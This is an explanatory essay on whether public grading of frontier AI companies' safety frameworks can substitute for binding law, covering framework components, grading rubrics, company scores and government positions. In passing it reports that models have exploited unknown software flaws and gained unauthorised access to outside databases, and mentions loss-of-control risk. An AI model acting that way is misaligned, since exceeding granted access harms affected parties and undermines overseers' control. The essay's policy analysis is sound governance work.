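# Can public scrutiny of AI companies' safety frameworks replace binding regulation?

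## What are company safety frameworks, and what would scrutiny have to do to replace law?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, publish safety frameworks explaining how they will keep catastrophic risks from their models at a level they call acceptable. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Governments, academics and civil-society groups publicly assess these documents and sometimes grade them. The question is whether this scrutiny can replace binding law.

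Much depends on the meaning of "catastrophic" and "acceptable". Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 10,000 people or cost society at least $100 billion, and they admit that the line is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number; the company uses the term in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. There is no universal standard for "acceptable" risk, as Alaga and colleagues point out, and each developer decides for itself how much risk to accept.

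### The four parts of a framework

Frameworks typically cover how companies identify, assess, mitigate and govern risk. Most companies list biological weapons as a concern, so that case will illustrate how the parts fit together.

To identify a risk, a company works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) does this for biological and similar weapons, which the company analyzed with biosecurity specialists. Making such a weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and attempts often fail. A model would help mostly by assisting over a long period and many exchanges, and much less by supplying a single fact. A company uses this kind of analysis to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it promises stronger safeguards (measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model). A model reaches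 OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets beside OpenAI's, is instead based on the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI.

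To assess whether a model has reached the threshold, companies ask it questions written by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. They also run uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. The results are rarely conclusive, because tests only approximate the real activity and a model may be capable of more than testers can get it to do.

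Mitigations are what a company commits to do if a model reaches a threshold. If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology, the company must protect it with security controls of a specified standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. The security controls mainly protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", which a model reaches if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole process of engineering or synthesising a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

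A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, found in December 2025 that nine of twelve frameworks had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Some frameworks also have a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards because of what rivals do. For example, when OpenAI revised its framework, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

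The remaining part of a framework is governance, which sets out who decides and who checks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic gives the main role to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether certain measures suffice. A company may also commission a third-party audit, a check by an independent body to which it gives non-public information.

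The best-known use of the rule came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than Anthropic's previous model on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers reported that it behaved unlike anything they had examined before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its weapons threshold, but concluded that it could not rule this out, and switched on the stronger protections as a precaution. These included classifiers (separate models that read the traffic and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons), limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. More recently, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities for computer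 attacks in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

An if-then rule is only as good as the argument that its response is enough to handle its trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a full argument would include, using terms from older industries. The company first states its risk tolerance, which is the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a measurable indicator of risk and a measurable indicator of control, and uses modelling to show that whenever the risk indicator reaches a given value, holding the control indicator at a corresponding value keeps the remaining risk within the tolerance. Companies seldom reason this explicitly. Ziosi and colleagues compared five frameworks with international risk-management standards and found that companies often don't state why they chose a threshold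 or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

### From one company to twelve

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a "beta" version, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised governments at the AI Seoul Summit that they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the American start-up Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

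The number has not changed since then, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from September, also counts twelve. The texts have changed a good deal. Zhu found nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. Several prominent developers are missing from the list. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, was still urging Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full framework.

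Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic still describes its policy as voluntary. Legislators in California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them, and some companies now keep two sets of documents. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The law may back only some of a company's promises, so readers need to check which document each promise is in.

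### Who examines the frameworks, and with what

Scrutiny here means the examination and public judgment of frameworks and conduct by people who have no power to punish. A government can also be a scrutiniser when it asks rather than compels. Before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a list of practices it thought they should follow. Academics then compared the companies' statements with 42 of those practices, in a review that Alaga and colleagues cite as one of the earliest of its kind. Government testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute go further and examine the models themselves. Members of parliament have more limited means, mainly open letters asking a company to account for a promise it seems to have missed.

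Outside government, scrutiny ranges from reading to testing. Alaga and colleagues proposed a rubric of seven criteria, including whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it and how likely the company is to comply. Stelling and colleagues, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. The Future of Life Institute assesses more than the frameworks. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, relying on public evidence and a survey. Five companies answered the survey, but xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not.

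Scrutinisers can read anything public without permission, but for more than that they usually depend on the company's consent or on an employee willing to talk. METR, which gets closer to the models than most outsiders, says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which provided the access.

Grading is scrutiny that gives each company a score or letter so that companies can be compared. Advocates hope it will start a race to the top, in which companies raise their safety standards to compare well with one another. They also hope it will expose safety washing, in which a company presents itself as safer than its conduct warrants. Whether grades do either is an empirical question.

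### The test for a substitute

Binding regulation has three elements: a duty set by law, a public body with the power to check whether companies comply, and a penalty for those that do not. Without the power to check, the public body has to trust companies to comply, and it can only complain about violations if there is no penalty. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, illustrates the duty and the penalty. Large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and the state's Attorney General enforces a civil penalty if they fail to, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The fine can reach $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. This is enforced self-regulation, because the state holds each company to rules the company wrote. It lies between pure self-regulation and a regime in which officials write the technical standards.

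If people want scrutiny to stand in for law, they need it to deliver what these elements are for. That comes to five jobs:

1. Set an adequate standard.
2. Find out whether companies meet it.
3. Make failure costly.
4. Reach the unwilling.
5. Hold when the stakes rise.

To set an adequate standard, graders need some idea of what would be good enough, because the best of a weak group of frameworks may still be weak. Companies then have to adopt that standard. Reading their frameworks isn't enough to find out whether they meet it, since a company can ignore an excellent framework or behave well despite a poor one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what individual companies report and has to assume that they are truthful.

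A company also has to face consequences when it fails to follow its framework. Unlike a court, which can impose a fine, a scrutiniser has to rely on other people's reactions. Engineers may prefer to work elsewhere, customers and investors may become wary, or officials may become less friendly. The harm to the company has to outweigh what it gains by not following the framework, which may be a great deal for a leading model.

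Law applies even to companies that would prefer to be exempt, but scrutiny most easily influences those that care about their reputation for safety, and these may need the pressure least. An early-2025 edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul and had not yet published one. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now trading as Z.ai) were among them and still had no full framework in mid-2026.

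Finally, scrutiny would have to hold companies to their commitments when the stakes rise. A commitment that is easy to keep this year may require a company next year to delay its most valuable product while a rival releases one. A company can rewrite its own policy at a board meeting, but it cannot repeal a statute, only lobby for its repeal. Anthropic gave up its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative ready.

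Law may do the five jobs poorly. Legislators can set a weak standard, regulators can lack staff, and a fine can be small relative to a company's revenue. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under California's law. A fair test therefore compares scrutiny as practised with law as written and enforced.

The strongest claim for scrutiny is that it can replace law, so that legislators can safely leave frontier AI companies to public judgment. For that, scrutiny must do all five jobs at least tolerably well, because nothing else would make up for a serious failure at any of them. For example, if graders knew everything but the worst companies ignored them, the public would know about the danger but couldn't stop it.

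A more modest claim is that scrutiny complements law. On this view, outside assessors may be worth having even if they could never discipline a company alone, as long as they do something useful that regulators would otherwise do badly or not at all. They might compare companies across borders, for example, or press for standards above the legal minimum. Stelling and colleagues suggest that regulators could use published assessments to judge whether frameworks meet legal requirements and where those requirements fall short.

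Scrutiny could also prepare regulators for law. Alaga and colleagues argue that regulators may one day have to judge frameworks however legislators write the rules, and that learning to do so takes time. Officials would have to check that a company's framework conforms to the statute if the statute prescribes one, or decide whether the framework keeps risk acceptable if that is all the statute requires. Practice in grading would help with both, even if no company changed its conduct because of a grade. Similarly, Anthropic thinks that third parties governing all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation, would probably be best placed to implement its recommendations for the industry, and that independent bodies might review companies' safety arguments on a voluntary basis in the shorter run.

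People easily move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. If a company publishes a better framework after a bad grade, that supports scrutiny as a complement to law. It does little to show that scrutiny can replace law unless the companies that ignore grades also improve, and unless the company keeps and follows its better framework the first time doing so is expensive. The claims can also work against each other in politics, because legislators who are convinced that public grading is enough are less likely to pass the law the graders were preparing for.

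## What is the case for relying on scrutiny rather than binding rules?

The case for scrutiny is mostly about timing. Frontier AI changes faster than legislatures usually act, and the people who understand it best work for the companies that build it, so a rule written early may oblige everyone to follow bad practice. Published frameworks give outsiders evidence about what works, which legislators need to write good rules. Companies also care how others judge them, and outsiders can start judging them today, in any country, without new legislation. Some people conclude that law should come later and others that it should come now with few requirements, but hardly anyone concludes that it should never come.

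### Objections to early rules, and the replies

The most familiar objection to binding rules is that AI advances faster than legislatures can act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI models could hardly write a usable line of code four years earlier and now write most of the code at the big AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law. The details of progress are also harder to predict than its general direction, so a statute that lists dangerous abilities will probably miss some. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei compared AI to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a dangerous power, such as accelerating to supersonic speed.

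But instead of containing such a list, a statute can be what Alaga and colleagues call goals-based, and require companies only to keep risks at an acceptable level. A legislature can also leave the details to a regulator who revises them as the technology changes. This moves much of the difficulty from the legislature to the regulator, who has to decide whether a company has met the goal while people disagree about what "acceptable" means. The slowness of legislation is also a reason to start early, because if a law takes three years to pass and legislators wait until the danger is plain, the law will come three years late.

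The next objection to binding rules is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Amodei calls this the Hayekian point, after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In frontier AI, companies hold much of that information. Amodei spent 10 to 20% of his time over three months on Anthropic's first framework, and a co-founder spent half of the same period on it. Few legislators could spend that much time on a bill, or would know enough to use the time well.

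However, knowing how to build and test a model doesn't entitle a company to decide how much risk other people should bear. Alaga and colleagues say companies should not "grade their own homework". They want governments, academics and civil society to grade frameworks, with governments making the final judgment on whether a framework is adequate and the others advising. A law can also draw on companies' knowledge by letting them design their own safeguards and requiring them to explain the design to officials.

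The remaining objection to binding rules is that early ones may lock in bad practices. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of major projects. Full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean-energy projects that would have helped the environment. Amodei thinks something similar could have happened with AI in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic could already foresee biological weapons and loss of control as dangers, but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. A law passed then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

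The usual alternative to mandating particular tests or safeguards is a law that requires companies to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. A company that finds a better test can then switch to it and disclose the new one. According to Amodei, Anthropic supported laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois because they would produce evidence for more precise rules later.

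Wildeford adds that existing laws still apply to AI in the meantime. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire, American regulators used a 1991 robocall law to impose a $6 million fine. This offers some reassurance about ordinary crimes but much less about catastrophic ones, because a fine or prison sentence comes after the harm, and Wildeford concedes that enforcing the law and containing the damage are separate problems.

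### What scrutiny offers in the meantime

If legislators should wait for evidence, frameworks can help produce it, because companies differ in how they set thresholds, run tests and choose safeguards, and outsiders can compare the results. A single method required by law would remove much of that variety. In 2023 Amodei hoped that governments would take the best elements of each company's framework and build testing and auditing regimes from them. Wildeford argues that a practice that has worked voluntarily is safer to put into law, since legislators have some reason to believe it won't backfire.

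Scrutiny also has to give companies a reason to improve. Alaga and colleagues think that many AI companies want to be seen as responsible, and that a race to the top is most likely if the grades are public and people see the grading as legitimate. Wildeford thinks companies also have a reason to keep their promises because breaking them might lead to public outrage and government action. But if companies keep their promises partly because they fear legislation, then scrutiny depends partly on the threat of law, and might become less effective if legislators announced that they would never act.

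The last advantage is that scrutiny can cross borders without a treaty. A grader in London can assess a company in California or Beijing as soon as it publishes something. Shared statements of principle make this easier by giving graders a common standard. On December 4, 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that promotes transatlantic dialogue, published ten voluntary principles on AI with the backing of King Charles and some of the most powerful AI companies. There are no penalties for ignoring these Dumfries House Principles, but as Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) points out, critics could later quote them back at the companies that signed up.

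### The evidence dilemma

In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. AI evolves so quickly that policymakers risk entrenching ineffective policies if they respond early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they delay. Gathering more evidence would help them avoid ineffective policies, but it also prolongs that exposure.

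Singer and colleagues favour a light law over waiting and relying on voluntary disclosure, because the law can itself produce the evidence policymakers need. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies a role in verifying what they say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach, under the old motto "trust but verify". Without a duty to disclose, policymakers would learn mainly what companies chose to tell them, and companies have the least reason to volunteer evidence that counts against them.

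If a disclosure law turns out to be a mistake, it will mostly have wasted some staff time, whereas a law that requires the wrong safeguard may leave people unprotected. This is a strong argument for requiring disclosure rather than having no law at all. It is a weaker argument for requiring only disclosure, and Singer and colleagues don't use it that way. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that it should not be the last. California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also observe that some risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

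### Promises as a stage towards law

Another version of the argument is that voluntary commitments are how an industry gets to good law. Wildeford describes the usual path. Individual companies write internal policies, such as Anthropic's. Governments then bring companies together to agree on broad goals, as the White House did in 2023 and governments did at Seoul a year later. As companies work out how to meet these goals, some methods become normal practice. Legislators can then make those methods compulsory if too few companies follow them, or add to them if they are too weak. In aviation, for example, airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations, and these practices became the basis of federal rules.

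Amodei described Anthropic's framework in similar terms in 2023, as "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". But a prototype for regulation is useful only if regulation follows. When seven companies made their promises to the White House, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it remained to be seen whether these would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

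Wildeford has doubts about the path too. Aviation had decades to develop its standards, while AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task within two or three years. Older industries could also learn from disasters. After a dam collapse at Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911, the state passed its first dam safety law. A catastrophe caused by AI might be too large for anyone to learn from. Companies also face a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others are careful. Wildeford therefore supports voluntary commitments as an interim step and expects they will have to become binding.

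Commitments may gain some legal force through negligence law even before legislators act. Someone harmed by a company's carelessness can sue, and the court must decide whether the company took reasonable care. Judges often look at what similar companies do. If several AI companies adopt a safeguard against a recognised risk, experts endorse it, and it becomes common in the industry, even if not universal, a claimant can point to a company's failure to use it as a sign of carelessness. Wildeford draws here on work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who discuss three situations in which a developer might be liable: it carelessly builds a model that creates a destructive computer worm, its system pursues a goal in a harmful way, or it fails to take reasonable precautions against malicious users.

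In negligence cases, courts could use the industry's safety frameworks as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. This could extend the frameworks' influence to companies that never published one, because a court can compare any developer with the rest of the industry. Graders' assessments of the frameworks might also help to show what experts regard as good practice. But courts usually act after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Industry customs are also a poor guide to reasonable care if the whole industry is careless. Negligence law is binding, but it doesn't provide a public body that checks on companies before anything goes wrong.

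A badly designed statute could even weaken liability by protecting compliant companies from lawsuits. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) says compliance should not by itself give a company immunity under state law. Supporters of liability therefore have reason to read new AI bills closely, including those they otherwise like.

### Who wants law later, and who wants none

Most of the people who make these arguments want scrutiny first and law later, and some of them think the time for law has come. Amodei's 2026 essay is the clearest example. It explains fully why early rules were risky, then argues that the time for transparency alone has passed. Amodei wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities related to computer attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He also wants the government to be able to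 block models that present unacceptable risks. The proposal follows the example of aircraft regulation.

The British government would put an international agreement before a domestic law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on November 30, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of major economies. Its principles include openness from developers about risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and checks by independent experts. Asked that day about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If countries agreed on principles first, companies that work in many countries might face similar national rules.

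This is a preference about what comes first, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has not ruled out a bill. But the government has set no timetable for one, and it hopes to agree the compact only in November 2027. Until then, it is asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them the help of its AI Security Institute. Burnham accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the summit. In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), he said that some people in the AI companies believe intervention is needed. Members of parliament are less willing to wait. Earlier in November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and stop dangerous ones.

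The Trump administration comes closest to offering voluntary measures in place of law. In June 2026 the President signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release, with classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* reports that David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, praised the order for forbidding any new licensing regime, while Senator Bernie Sanders objected that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect Americans. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with the President on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism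 and police yourselves," and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary.

Even this position relies mainly on companies checking themselves and on officials testing models out of public view, so it does not defend public scrutiny as a replacement for law. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, and outsiders can't hold a company to a standard they haven't seen. Some critics also doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April effectively amount to a licensing regime. A reader could use the premises above to argue that scrutiny can fully replace regulation, but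 none of the people cited here defends that view.

### What law would cost

Opponents of early legislation are right that even well-written laws burden companies. Mandatory testing takes staff, money and time, which a large company can spare more easily than a small one. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argues that Amodei's proposal would especially burden developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and that Amodei does not address this. He would require the tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. This would exempt most small firms, but not a developer with one very large model and no compliance department.

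Established companies may also capture the process, so that the rules serve them better than the public. They have the expertise that legislators need, and they can afford to draft bills and campaign for them. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal alongside Amodei's essay and promised substantial money to support its policy ideas. The company may well be sincere, but it could still find it natural to propose requiring what it already does and its rivals don't. Independent advice helps, but advisers struggle to stay independent in a field with so few experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another writer went into government, joining California's emergency services office.

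A regulator that can't hire people who understand a company's safety tests may approve whatever the company sends it, or demand paperwork that is easy to check but has little to do with safety. Officials may also use their powers for political ends. Amodei's proposal would limit the power to block models to four specified risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These dangers are a reason to define the powers narrowly. They would remain without a statute, because officials can also pressure companies informally, with fewer rules about how they do it.

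### What would have to be true

The case for scrutiny first, with law to follow, depends on several factual claims:

- Legislators who acted now would probably get even general duties wrong, such as duties to disclose tests and report incidents. If they would only get the technical details wrong, the argument supports a light law.
- What companies disclose voluntarily is enough for outsiders to learn which practices work.
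- Companies care enough about public judgment to improve their conduct as well as their documents.
- Voluntary commitments bring good legislation closer, or at least don't delay it.
- Legislators will have time to use the evidence before a catastrophe happens.

The case for permanently replacing law with scrutiny depends on two further claims. The first is that scrutiny can do the five jobs expected of law without legal powers, even when a company could lose its lead to a rival or cares little about its reputation for safety. The second is that binding rules would do more harm, through regulatory capture, poor enforcement and the burden on smaller developers, than the failures that scrutiny would leave uncorrected.

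## How are safety frameworks graded, and what grades have companies received?

None of the graders discussed below has given an AI company top marks for safety, and most companies have received poor ones, though the grades vary greatly by grader. Anthropic came first every time, with 82% in 2023, 34% in SaferAI's assessment of frameworks, and a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. These scores don't show a decline, because the graders looked at different things, compared them with different standards and added up the results in different ways.

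### The GovAI rubric

Alaga and colleagues wrote their 2024 rubric at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) for other people to apply. It has three categories. Effectiveness is about whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, and adherence is about whether the company will follow it. Assurance is about whether outsiders can get good reasons to believe that the framework would work and that the company will follow it. The categories contain seven criteria, and each criterion has a few indicators, 21 in all, to help graders decide on a grade.

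| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Clear causal pathways from the company's measures to acceptable risk; empirical evidence for them; agreement among experts |
| | Robustness | Safety margins; overlapping methods in case one fails; stress tests of the framework; regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; competence of the company; time, money and talent set aside |
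| | Compliance | Clear responsibility for each task; incentives to comply; monitoring; oversight by named people or teams |
| | Empowerment | Resources for the staff who carry out the framework; their freedom from interference |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; reasons for each commitment |
| | External scrutiny | Expert review of whether the framework would work; audits of whether the company carries it out |

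Credibility is the most demanding of these, because graders are supposed to compare the framework with the danger, not with other companies' practices. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone has formally verified that it is safe. In that case, a company could adopt every practice that experts now recommend and still deserve a low grade.

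The criteria can also conflict. A promise to train nothing without a formal proof of safety would score well on credibility but badly on feasibility if nobody knew how to produce the proof. A company that promises very little will score well on feasibility because its promises are easy to keep. Graders who look at only one of these criteria will therefore reward either unrealistic promises or weak ones.

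Graders give the framework a letter for each criterion, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They consider how far it satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. An A means any further improvement would be marginal. A C means the framework covers the core of the criterion, but the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. A D or lower means the company is clearly not doing enough.

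Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The one that requires the fewest resources is a survey, in which independent experts, preferably more than 20, grade each criterion and can explain their grades. The organisers then publish the average grade and ideally the spread. A survey draws on judgment that experts would struggle to put into words, but its rigid format leaves little room for context and doesn't allow debate.

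In a Delphi study, participants fill in the survey, read anonymised summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades if they want to. This can expose bad reasons for a grade, but it takes a lot of organising, and participants may be swayed by the most eminent person in the room instead of the best argument.

In an audit, the graders may interview staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests. This helps most with questions that outsiders can hardly answer from a published document, such as whether the safety staff have enough resources and can resist the product team. But audits are slow and expensive, and they work only if the company cooperates. None of the exercises described below was an audit.

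The paper that introduced the rubric lists six limitations. The rubric can show a company what to improve but not how, because it contains no example commitments. Its concepts, such as robustness, are hard to measure objectively. Graders need expertise that few people have. The list of criteria is probably incomplete. Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart, especially in the middle of the scale. The rubric also weights all criteria equally, even though some matter more than others.

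Alaga and colleagues illustrate the last problem with a framework that gets an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. Such a framework probably wouldn't work, yet if an A is worth four points and an F zero, its average is 2.9, nearly a B. They therefore advise against giving a single overall grade. Because they expect readers to average the letters anyway, they also offer a sample formula for combining the categories more sensibly.

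### How the scoring rule picks the winner

The formula multiplies the categories instead of averaging them, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose graders score two companies from 0 to 1 on each category. Company X gets 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.9 for adherence and 0.2 for assurance, so it has a good framework and will probably follow it, but outsiders can confirm almost none of this. Company Y gets 0.6 on all three. Company X would rank higher if the scores were averaged (0.67 to 0.60), but Company Y ranks higher when they are multiplied (0.22 to 0.16).

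| | Company X | Company Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.67 | (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.60 | X |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.22 | Y |

Averaging the scores lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another, whereas multiplying them gives a result near zero if any one score is near zero. Multiplying seems right for effectiveness and adherence, since an excellent framework protects nobody if the company ignores it. It is less clearly right for assurance, because a secretive company may still be safe. Someone judging how far the public can rely on a company would include all three scores, but someone estimating danger might multiply only effectiveness and adherence, which would put X well ahead, by 0.81 to 0.36.

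The sample formula also has a flaw. It gives each category a weight and then multiplies everything together:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Because the scores are multiplied together, the three weights combine into one number that scales every company's result equally, so no choice of positive weights can change the ranking. Doubling the weight on effectiveness, for example, raises X from 0.16 to 0.32 and Y from 0.22 to 0.43, and Y still ranks higher. A weight affects the ranking in a product only if it is an exponent. Squaring the effectiveness score gives X 0.146 and Y 0.130, which puts X ahead. Ordinary weights do matter in an average, where counting assurance twice lowers X's score to 0.55 and leaves Y's at 0.60.

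A grader who publishes only a final score leaves out important information. Two people could agree on every fact about companies X and Y and on every category score, yet still disagree about which company is ahead if they weight the categories differently.

### Grading what companies write

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies' policies against the 42 practices the British government recommended before the 2023 Bletchley summit. The Cambridge-led review involved fifteen researchers. A policy earned two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for not meeting it. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

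Anthropic got 82% of the 84 available points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The group also converted the percentages to letter grades, which gave Anthropic a B and Meta an F.

On this scale, a company whose policy was vague enough to "maybe" meet all 42 practices would have scored 50%, slightly more than Meta. Some practices were also easy to meet. All six companies satisfied the one on conducting research to advance AI safety, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. Anthropic lost points on data partly because it seems to have thought the government was asking only about users' data, when the practices covered training data in general.

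Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI used a much more demanding standard, which they borrowed from older industries and call an aspirational benchmark. Their 65 criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment (the safeguards a company uses and how it checks them), and risk governance.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, 25% on one it covers partially and 50% on one it covers moderately. Scores above 50% require substantial detail. A company that says it "may" do something scores less than one that says it will. Anthropic scored 100% on testing frequency because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. The South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.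 Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score is 18%. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. None scored more than 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. The median for measures against losing control of a model was only 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

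At least some of the low scores reflect what companies have chosen to promise, rather than a benchmark too strict for any young industry. Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion, and found that a company that copied its peers' best practice throughout would get 54%, three times the median.

Companies have the most to gain from copying each other in governance, where the best existing practices would add up to 75% and the median is 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could adopt without inventing anything. In risk analysis, the best existing practices reach only 39%, which may mean that nobody yet has good methods. The 54% may also be inflated, because 16 of the 65 highest scores come only from companies outside the leading five developers, and companies with weaker models may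 promise more because they don't expect to have to deliver soon.

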